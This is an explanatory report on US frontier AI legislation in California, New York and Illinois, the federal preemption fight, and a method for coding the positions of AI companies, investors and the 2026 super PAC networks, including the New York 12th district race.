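# Political coalitions on frontier AI rules and the actors who might bridge them

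## What frontier AI rules would require and who takes sides

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Since 2023 legislators in the United States and elsewhere have tried to write rules for these developers, and companies, campaigners and officials have disagreed about almost every part of those rules. By December 2026 California, New York and Illinois had enacted frontier AI laws, but Congress had not. The White House had directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

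American legislators distinguish frontier models from others by the computing power used to train them. California's SB 53 covers any broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws. Later fine-tuning counts toward the total. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds.

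The computing power used to train a model is a rough indicator of how dangerous it is. The European Union sets the threshold for its top tier at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26, and its AI Office can add individual models that fall below it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Using outside estimates from May 2026, CSIS counted three models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the two. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, so the true number above 10^26 is probably much higher.

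Most AI laws regulate how AI is used. *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, from the policy-tracking firm MultiState, contrasts frontier bills with bills on algorithmic discrimination, which bind any organization that uses AI tools. Frontier laws bind the developer, often before anyone has put the model to a particular use, and they concern rare but very large harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. SB 53 places no duties on a bank that uses a chatbot to screen loans, and it doesn't require the chatbot's developer to prevent biased lending.

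### What the three state laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Large developers must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they decide that a model has become dangerous, what they do then, how they protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft, and how they manage risks from their own internal use of the model. California does not prescribe an acceptable level of risk, so developers write their own commitments, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each breach. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

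New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and adopted California's revenue test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, still gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to register with a new state office and pay the office's costs.

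Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the yearly independent audit as what takes the law beyond those of the other two states.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main start dates | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Registration January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 |
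| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None, but developers disclose the role of outside evaluators | None, but developers disclose the role of outside evaluators | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| State registration | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
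| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

CSIS gives the Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets it at 72 hours, so anyone recording such terms should work from the enacted text.

### Seven questions that divide the actors

1. Should developers have to publish safety plans and report incidents? SB 53 is the plainest example of a law that makes them do so. Disagreement is narrowest here. CSIS found that published frameworks, risk assessments and mitigation measures recur across state bills, European rules and the companies' own commitments, and that the state bills which became law were the modest ones that mirrored industry practice.

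2. Should outsiders check the developer's work? Under SB 315 the auditor and the developer may have no financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit tests whether the company has met its duties under the act, including the duty to follow its own framework, so a clean report does not certify that a model is safe. Legislators in both California and New York wrote outside checks into earlier drafts and later took them out.

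3. Should the government see a model before release, and should it be able to hold the model back? An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access. A stronger proposal, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed, would make testing compulsory at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates frontier models. But CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the testers missed their deadline. A licensing system would add the missing veto. The government has other levers too: on June 12, 2026, it used export controls to bar non-US citizens from two Anthropic models.

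4. Should states or Congress make the rules? Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. A federal ceiling bars states from stricter rules, while a federal floor sets a minimum and lets stricter state rules stand. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, has moved from one toward the other. As introduced, its Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas, and its Democratic sponsor's outline of November 19 would let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). States preempt as well. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.

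5. Who can sue, and for what? The RAISE Act creates no private right of action, so only the state can bring a case for breaking it. It leaves existing legal remedies alone, and an injured person would have to rely on those. Some actors want new liability for severe harms. A competing idea is a safe harbor, which shields companies from lawsuits if they have followed the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology described liability without a blanket safe harbor as the backstop of the proposal it reviewed, and also as the hardest piece to pin down.

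6. Should the law pause or ban AI above some level of capability? None of the three state laws does. The first version of RAISE came near it, since it would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself judged to carry an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against a model that could cause catastrophe, as the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes. Both measures turn on the danger of a particular model. A capability ban would catch every system past the line, however carefully its developer had built it.

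7. Should frontier rules travel with rules on children, jobs and data centers? Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and, for popular chatbots that minors might use, a child protection plan. An Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, joins the same two subjects. A package can win over people who care more about chatbots and teenagers than about bioweapons, but it also collects the opponents of every part. It can be slow as well: the Great American AI Act, a federal draft of 269 pages, would have gone to as many as eight House committees if its authors had not split it up, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported.

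### Why "for or against regulation" misleads

Seven questions with two possible answers each allow 128 combinations of views. The labels "for regulation" and "against regulation" describe only two of them. Many of the combinations have no defenders, but some actors do hold views that neither label describes.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants strict federal standards, with the government checking compliance until a private auditing market matures. It accepts that federal law should override some state laws, but only narrowly and under certain conditions. The Institute for Law & AI called the Great American AI Act the best attempt yet at a federal framework for frontier AI, but said it "should not be passed" in its current form. The institute wanted narrower preemption of state laws and somewhat stronger federal powers. In a simple count of supporters and opponents,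 it would be on the same side as companies that thought the draft too strict.

The White House is hard to place too. In February 2026 its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs told a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Four months later the administration set up its voluntary scheme for early access to new models. It may have objected to the duties in the Utah bill or to a state imposing them, and recording its position only as "against" doesn't show which. OpenAI has endorsed the shared core of the three state laws as the basis of a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so it supports state action with the goal of national uniformity.

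### The kinds of actor

Developers would have to follow the rules and pay any fines. Their investors, mainly venture capital firms, often also own shares in smaller companies that build on frontier models, so their interests can differ from those of the largest developers. Trade groups represent many companies. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), for instance, argues for a single national standard.

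Advocacy groups differ widely in what they want to prevent. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose background is in privacy and civil liberties, has opposed each federal move against state AI laws since December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Other groups focus on catastrophic risk.

Legislators in Congress and the states write the bills. Governors sign or veto them and sometimes negotiate the text, as Hochul did with RAISE. The White House cannot pass a statute, but it can lobby and issue orders, such as Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which directed federal agencies to contest state AI laws. Among the agencies, CAISI tests models, and the Federal Trade Commission sought comment in July 2026 on a statement that existing federal law may already displace some state AI rules. EPIC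 replied that the commission has no such authority.

### Camps and coalitions

A camp is a set of actors with similar positions, even if they have never spoken to one another. A coalition is a set of actors who coordinate. The difference matters because coordination is often harder to observe than similar positions.

*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) records that Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, and California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, both objected when President Trump signed the December 2025 order. Agreeing on this one question puts them in the same camp only if they also agree on several others, and it is not evidence of a coalition. The letter that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed in June 2026 against a federal freeze on state AI laws is evidence of coordination, though its signers may well disagree about audits.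 In a third case, the California Legislature lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project as the source, meaning the sponsors, of SB 53.

Political scientists' standard tool for studying this kind of dispute is the advocacy coalition framework, which Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed from the late 1980s to explain policy fights that last a decade or more. Under the framework, a coalition needs both shared beliefs and coordination, and beliefs come in three layers. Deep values are general convictions, such as how far to trust government over private companies, and they hardly ever change. Policy aims apply those values to one field, such as the aim of placing binding duties on developers of dangerous models, and they change slowly, usually after a shock or long experience. Design details, such as a reporting deadline or the size of a fine, change most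 easily, and the framework predicts that coalitions will bargain mostly over these.

The history of RAISE partly fits that prediction. The fines fell by 90%, while the duty to publish and follow a safety framework survived. But the bill also lost its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Whether that ban was a detail depends on the actor, and for someone who wants to keep dangerous models off the market, it was the most important part of the bill.

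Preemption is just as hard to assign to a layer. At a Washington panel on December 1, 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective" and that the goal was a harmonized national approach (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That makes preemption a means, and so perhaps negotiable. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican who wrote HB 286, defended states' authority over matters such as children's online safety and fraud, but would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. If state authority is a deep value for Fiefia, he will not give it up for better audit terms, but he might for a strong federal law if his position rests on a judgment about which government is likelier to act.

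### Timeline, 2023 to 2026

The closing entries draw partly on Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Senate holds a hearing on AI oversight in a year when OpenAI openly advocates licensing for powerful models | CSIS |
| Autumn 2023 | President Biden's Executive Order 14110 sets a compute threshold; governments meet at the UK AI Safety Summit | CSIS |
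| September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53 | CSIS |
| July 1, 2025 | The Senate votes 99–1 to drop a ten-year freeze on state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| September 29, 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
| December 2025 | Trump signs Executive Order 14365; Hochul signs the first version of RAISE | CSIS |
| March 2026 | The White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard; Hochul signs the final RAISE text | Broadband Breakfast; *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* |
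| June 2026 | Two House members release the Great American AI Act; the White House sets up voluntary early access to models | Saxena; CSIS |
| July 6, 2026 | Pritzker signs SB 315 | Levi and colleagues |
| July 23, 2026 | The same two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
| November 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress; the FRONTIER Act's Democratic sponsor proposes a federal floor | Lau and colleagues; Broadband Breakfast |
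| December 1, 2026 | Fiefia tells the Washington panel of plans to bring the Utah bill back | Keith |

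## Recording the positions of AI developers and their investors

Coding a position means using a document that others can check to record what an actor supports or opposes on one specific question, such as outside audits, at a given date. Developers' positions are hard to code because a company's lobbyists, trade groups, executives and staff often act separately. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's president paid for a campaign network that OpenAI disowned, while some OpenAI employees gave money to the candidate the network was trying to defeat.

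### What each kind of evidence is worth

Letters on specific bills are the best evidence of a company's position, because the company signs them, refers to a dated text and usually gives reasons. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, drew many such letters. It would have required developers to test any model that cost more than $100 million to train, and to be able to shut it down completely. More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed it, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, and a state Senate analysis counted over three opponents for every supporter. Such tallies help a coder find the letters, but the coder still has to read them. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed the bill while insisting that they supported reasonable regulation. In its August 2024 letter, OpenAI argued that the federal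 government should make the rules on frontier risks, so the letter yields two entries, one for opposition to SB 1047 and one for a preference for federal over state rules. Companies write these letters to change a bill, however, so a stated objection may be only an opening position in a negotiation.

Federal law requires lobbyists to file quarterly reports naming the client, the sum and the bills or issues they worked on, but they need not state which side they took. Changes to the bill sometimes indicate the side. In 2024, California legislators considered fining social media companies for harm to children, and lobbying reports showed that Meta, Snap and several trade groups had worked on the bill. A coder with only those reports could have recorded no more than "active, direction unknown" for each of them. But by the time the bill left a Senate committee, amendments had lowered the fines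 and raised the legal threshold, and Pluribus News reported that the amendments closely followed Meta's recommendations.

Signing a code commits a company to its text, though often voluntarily and sometimes only in part. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. These choices don't show which companies wanted the AI Act, because it was already law. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that six technology executives signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump in 2026 and promised to work with "independent auditors". A company might sign because it favors compulsory audits, or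 because it hopes that a voluntary promise will make them unnecessary. The record should therefore list the signature as a voluntary commitment and leave the company's position on an audit law open until it takes one. The same applies to the Paris Call of November 2026, which companies could also sign.

A company chooses the subject of its public proposals and leaves out what it prefers not to discuss. In November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed limiting or pacing frontier model development. A coder should separate what a company will do alone, what it will do if its rivals agree, and what it wants the law to require. Only the last is a position on frontier rules. A company can sincerely offer to slow down alongside its competitors and still oppose a law requiring it to.

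Campaign spending is costly, so it is good evidence that a donor cares, but it is poor evidence of what the donor wants because it pays for advertisements about a person rather than a clause in a bill. For example, the super PAC Jobs and Democracy told the Federal Election Commission (FEC) in its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) that it had bought $209,269 of digital advertising and $212,520 of television time on June 5 to support Alex Bores in New York's 12th district. The form has boxes for the payee, date, sum, candidate, and support or opposition, but none for the reason, which leaves little to code about the donor's position.

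### Rules for the awkward cases

*Support if amended* means that the company does not support the current text. The entry should list the changes the company asked for, and the coder should wait for a new statement before recording support, since a company that gets most of its amendments may still stay neutral. Anthropic took this position on SB 1047 in July 2024. After Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, amended it, Anthropic told Newsom in an August letter that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". This is weaker than an endorsement, so "leaning support" is a fair code. A tracker with only "support" and "oppose" columns would exaggerate the change by listing Anthropic as an opponent in July and a supporter in August.

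If a company has no recorded position, it may have declined to take one, or nobody may have found its statement yet. Declining is a finding to record, while a statement not yet found is a gap in the data, and neither should be read as consent. Filling a gap with the positions of similar companies would assume that the camps exist before anyone has tested whether they do.

When a company changes its position, the coder adds a new dated entry and keeps the old one. It also matters whether the company changed its view or the bill changed. Anthropic's position on SB 1047 shifted after the bill was amended, so the company may not have changed its mind. OpenAI's record is more mixed. It advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, opposed SB 1047 in 2024 and by 2026 had endorsed the core of the three state laws. Its support for regulation may have weakened and then recovered. But licensing,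 SB 1047 and the later transparency laws involve very different duties, so OpenAI may instead have believed throughout that it would accept modest duties if they were uniform across the country.

A trade group gets its own entry, and the coder does not attribute its position to its members. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry coalition, derided SB 1047 as "based on science fiction fantasies", but membership in such a coalition doesn't show that a company sees catastrophic risk that way. The company may belong because of tax or copyright policy, or it may be glad to have the group say what it would rather not say itself. If a member publicly disagrees with the group, the coder records the member's stated position. If the member stays quiet, the coder can record the membership as a tie, which is useful for finding coalitions, and leave the position open.

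*Executives and owners.* An executive's personal statement is not the company's position, but it is stronger evidence of that position when the executive controls the company. Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, mildly endorsed SB 1047 in a post on X. The post is some evidence of xAI's position, but the entry should name Musk as the speaker.

### Seven companies

The table applies these rules. "Open" marks an entry that still needs a primary statement. Every company's entry for the Paris Call and every entry on legal limits to the pace of development are also open.

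| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act | EU code (2025) | Company election money (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July: support if amended. August: leaning support | September: support | December 2025: welcomed it | Signed | $40 million to Public First Action |
| OpenAI | August: opposed | August: asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU arrangements instead | 2026: endorsed the core it shares with other state laws | Signed | None to Leading the Future, by both organizations' account |
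| Google | Opposed | Open | Open | Signed | Corporate PAC that gives to both parties |
| Meta | Opposed | Open | Open | July: refused | $65 million announced for two state-level super PACs |
| Microsoft | Open | Open | Open | Signed | Corporate PAC that gives to both parties |
| xAI | August: Musk's personal post in favor; company open | Open | Open | Signed one chapter | Open |
| Andreessen Horowitz | June: a partner spoke against it | Open | Open | Not a developer | $50 million to Leading the Future, together with its founders |

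Even with its many gaps, the table shows that these companies can't be ranked simply from most to least willing to accept rules. Google and Meta both opposed California's SB 1047 but took different positions on the EU code. xAI's owner favored SB 1047, yet xAI signed less of the EU code than Google did. Only Anthropic and OpenAI have an entry in every column, and they disagreed most clearly over SB 1047. Their positions on the later, milder state laws are closer, although Anthropic endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI tried to have compliance with rules elsewhere count as compliance with it.

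Microsoft's row is nearly empty, and its election donations don't show where it stands on frontier AI rules. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon all have corporate PACs that give to federal candidates of both parties, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. A company with interests in taxes, procurement and antitrust would give to both parties whatever it thought about frontier models.

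Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, is an investor, not a developer. Anjney Midha, a partner at the firm, warned in June 2024 that SB 1047 would set a precedent for other states and damage innovation well beyond California. The firm has invested in OpenAI, but a coder should not assume that it speaks for OpenAI.

### The campaign networks and their donors

Super PACs are American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. In 2026 the AI industry spent its election money mainly through two networks of super PACs, and two smaller groups spent against candidates they saw as the industry's allies.

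Leading the Future wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. It funds Think Big, which spends on Democratic contests, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. A late addition, Building the Future, put all of its $2.51 million behind Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Transformer's *Building the Future* (2026). Four people supplied nearly all of the $75.1 million that Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* attributes to the lead committee. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of a16z, and $12.5 million each from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna Brockman. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000.

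Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the network had announced a larger total, more than $140 million. Part of the difference may be pledges, and part may be donations to the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which does not have to disclose its donors. Coders should enter money received and pledges in separate columns.

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, responded to Leading the Future by founding Public First to support candidates who favor AI safeguards. Public First's parent, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. It funds Jobs and Democracy on the Democratic side and Defending Our Values on the Republican side. It has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026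 election*.

The filings do not establish that Anthropic paid for the advertisements. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had barred the use of its first $20 million to influence federal elections. At least $5.5 million that the nonprofit had sent to its super PACs by then must therefore have come from other donors, whom it has not named. Anthropic's gift may still have helped indirectly by funding work that other donors would otherwise have had to pay for. Some people at Anthropic also gave to the super PACs under their own names. Transformer's *Public First* (2026) lists $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and nearly as much from Peter Lofgren, a member of its technical staff.

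Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together have different backers and a different purpose. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) describes Guardrails Alliance as drawing on AI industry employees, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy lead Tomorrow Together. Both groups mainly attack candidates. Guardrails Alliance has said its goal is to make AI money "politically toxic".

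### How much the networks spent

Gage gives the figures most often used for the midterms, from the publication Transformer's campaign finance tracker. By November 6, 2026, the industry's side had spent $27.9 million on independent expenditures, meaning advertising and other efforts for or against candidates made without coordinating with a campaign. Public First, its allies and the two smaller groups had spent $44.4 million.

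The first figure, $27.9 million, is almost certainly too low. Leading the Future spent $27.38 million on primaries alone, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which retells a TechCrunch report. Building the Future spent another $2.51 million on Graham, starting in mid-October, which brings the network's total to at least $29.89 million. By late November, Citation Needed had counted $37.3 million across 50 races. Committees must report large independent expenditures within a day or two in the closing weeks of a campaign, so late filings are unlikely to explain the $9.4 million gap between the two trackers. More likely, they counted different filings.

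Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) give later figures for Public First's own committees. As of December 1, the figures were $18.49 million for Jobs and Democracy and $7.88 million for Defending Our Values, or $26.4 million in total. Leading the Future therefore outspent Public First on candidates by more than $10 million, and the "safety" side is ahead only when the tracker includes the other groups.

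Some published totals are larger. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* puts Public First at more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future at at least $54 million. Such totals can include work that FEC candidate reports do not cover. One example is the $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards, which Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in July in *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*.

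A coder can also inflate a total by accidentally counting both a transfer between committees and the receiving committee's spending of that money. Leading the Future's lead committee reported disbursements of $52.16 million up to October 14, but $47 million of that went to other committees, as Libnanews' *Demokratisches Primat von 2028* points out. Totals also depend on which committees are included. The advocacy group Tech Oversight tracked 17 committees in *Election 2026* (2026) and had already reached a total of $54 million by June 12.

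| Network | Main known donors | Spending on candidates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | $37.3 million (late November) | 41 of 48 candidates elected; lost three competitive general elections |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to the nonprofit; Anthropic staff | $26.4 million (December 1) | 10 of 17 candidates elected |
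| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees; two educators' unions | Total open; over $1 million against two candidates | All 5 general-election targets lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Open | Open | All 6 targets lost |

The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, filed a complaint over the committees Think Big and American Mission. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, it said each committee paid nearly all its money to a single company set up shortly after the committee itself. If the complaint is right, the public cannot tell which vendors worked on the committees' advertisements.

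### What the tracker's two labels hide

Transformer's tracker labels Leading the Future "pro-innovation" and the other three networks "pro-safety". Gage objects that the second label merges groups with different aims. Public First wants binding rules on frontier developers and wants both parties to champion the issue. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together worry more about who controls AI than about the technology, and they want Democrats to be the party that stands up to the industry. Public First would naturally fund a Republican who promised to vote for safety audits, but Tomorrow Together might still target that candidate. The groups also disagree about whether the industry should finance candidates at all, and Public First's largest known donor is an AI company.

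The label "pro-innovation" is not much better. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026) report in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* that Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but that Congress should take the lead. The group calls for a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The clearer disagreement is over preemption. Public First's goals for 2027 include federal AI laws that leave states free to make their own rules, according to *Anthropic готовит политическую кампанию против Big Tech перед выборами в США* (2026), an article about one of its memos. A coder should enter each network's position on preemption and leave its position on audits or incident reports open until it takes one, because advertisements are unlikely to reveal it.

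### An executive's gift

A donation by a company's president needs a separate entry from the company's own position, as OpenAI's case illustrates. OpenAI wrote in a post of June 1, 2026 that no outside political group speaks for it, and it describes the Brockmans' $25 million as a personal gift. Leading the Future's spokesperson denied that OpenAI had ever funded the network. The documents therefore support recording the gift as Brockman's position rather than OpenAI's.

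Some evidence links OpenAI to Leading the Future. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, was among those who advised on setting up the network, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded the project, that "OpenAI is just one of them", and that the corporate funders "all have a say". OpenAI replied that neither it nor the Brockmans had given anything to Build American AI, and that Lehane had no current role. Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" loosely to mean Brockman. It is safest to record the tie between OpenAI and Leading the Future as disputed and to leave the entries for OpenAI's positions on bills unchanged.

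Trackers often don't separate personal donations from corporate ones. Citation Needed groups donors by employer and shows an AI company as having given $25 million to the network, exactly the amount the Brockmans contributed. Readers who see only the company total will mistake it for corporate money.

OpenAI's staff did not treat the gift as their own, and they pressed Lehane about the network at a tense meeting in May. Brockman later wrote to colleagues that it had "become so much of a distraction for people here" and that the couple had no plans to give more, according to Truthout's *Reject AI Billionaire Cash, Progressive Caucus Leader Casar Tells Democrats*. The couple had been expected to give another $25 million.

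Reuters reports that a16z and its founders, Andreessen and Horowitz, together gave Leading the Future $50 million. The firm's partner had also argued publicly against SB 1047. Because the donations are consistent with that public position and the donors run the firm, it is reasonable to code a16z itself as a backer of Leading the Future's aims.

Anthropic's $40 million donation can be coded without such inference, because the company gave the money itself and explained why. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in February that "vast resources have flowed to political organizations" opposed to efforts to mobilize people about AI's risks. David Sacks, then the White House's AI and crypto czar, had accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning that it wanted rules that would hurt its competitors. The donation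 is consistent with both explanations, but this doesn't affect the coding, which records what a company supports and not why. Motive does matter when assessing whether the company would keep supporting a rule that hurt it more than its rivals.

Meta also spent its own money, but on state politics, so the spending will not appear in a federal tracker. It announced $45 million for one super PAC and $20 million for another in California. By late June both were dormant, and Meta had spent a total of $1.9 million through two other committees, in Texas and Illinois, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

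Musk spent more than $445 million, according to NDTV Profit, far more than both AI networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, trace about half of that sum to Republicans in Texas. His spending is less useful to a coder than theirs because nothing connects it to any of the seven questions about frontier rules.

### The race in New York's 12th district

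Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, was the lead sponsor of the RAISE Act. In 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for an open House seat in Manhattan on a platform that included independent safety tests for frontier models. He was the only candidate Leading the Future spent money to oppose in that election cycle.

Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him, more than half of what the Public First network spent on candidates that year. Another $3.3 million came from You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, and $2.5 million from Dream NYC, a group backed by AI workers. On June 23, Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35% to 39%, with most votes counted.

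The race is fairly strong evidence of what Leading the Future wants, because the network spent more than a fifth of its money on defeating Bores, who wrote a state frontier law. It is much weaker evidence of what AI companies want. Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary* shows that by June 4 Bores had received $186,000 from Anthropic employees, $73,800 from Google's, $57,500 from OpenAI's, $23,000 from Microsoft's and $16,250 from Meta's. Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta also gave to Public First's super PACs. If employees' gifts revealed their employers' positions, all five companies would count as supporters of Bores, and Google and Meta would have to be coded as favoring strict frontier rules. The gifts show that opinion inside the companies is divided, and they belong in a separate record of individuals.

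Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* gives reasons to doubt that the $8 million defeated Bores. Lasher was always the favorite, with endorsements from Governor Hochul and Jerry Nadler, the district's retiring congressman. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind Lasher, more than Think Big spent against Bores. Bores also gained ground after the attacks began. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. He trailed by nine points in an April poll and by four points or less in May polls.

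The attacks brought Bores national attention and drew in far more money from the other side, but the evidence doesn't prove that they backfired, because Bores might have risen anyway as voters got to know the candidates. The May polls also came too early to measure the effect of most of the spending. Trackers had recorded $9.67 million from AI super PACs by June 4, and the final total was about $29 million, so roughly two-thirds of the money came in the last three weeks.

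The result also should not be read as a vote on AI rules. Think Big's advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with immigration enforcement contracts. Bores says he left the job over that work. Coding the outcome as a win for light rules would misstate the position of the winner, Lasher, who did not oppose regulation and had promised to support a national moratorium on building data centers. In the victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" not to expect any deference.

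The attack may also have been meant to deter other legislators. Leading the Future borrowed its methods from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which spent $40 million in 2024 to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown and so warned other politicians off. If deterrence was the aim, the attack's success depends on whether legislators elsewhere became less willing to sponsor frontier AI bills, which the Manhattan vote count doesn't measure.

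### Win rates and the Democratic wave

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, most of them in safe seats, and 41 won. It lost all three of the competitive general elections in which Gage counts it as having picked a side. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* reported in March that the network was backing candidates who were going to win anyway, while Public First put money into close races. Backing safe winners can still be useful to a donor who wants access to the next Congress. But a high win rate in safe seats is almost no evidence that the spending influenced results, and Public First's lower rate of 10 in 17 doesn't show that it spent badly.

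The November results are even harder to interpret, since Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together were together credited with defeating their targets in all eleven attempts. Both groups list Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, so the eleven targets were ten people, nine of them Republicans. Most would have been at risk of losing that year even without any AI money against them.

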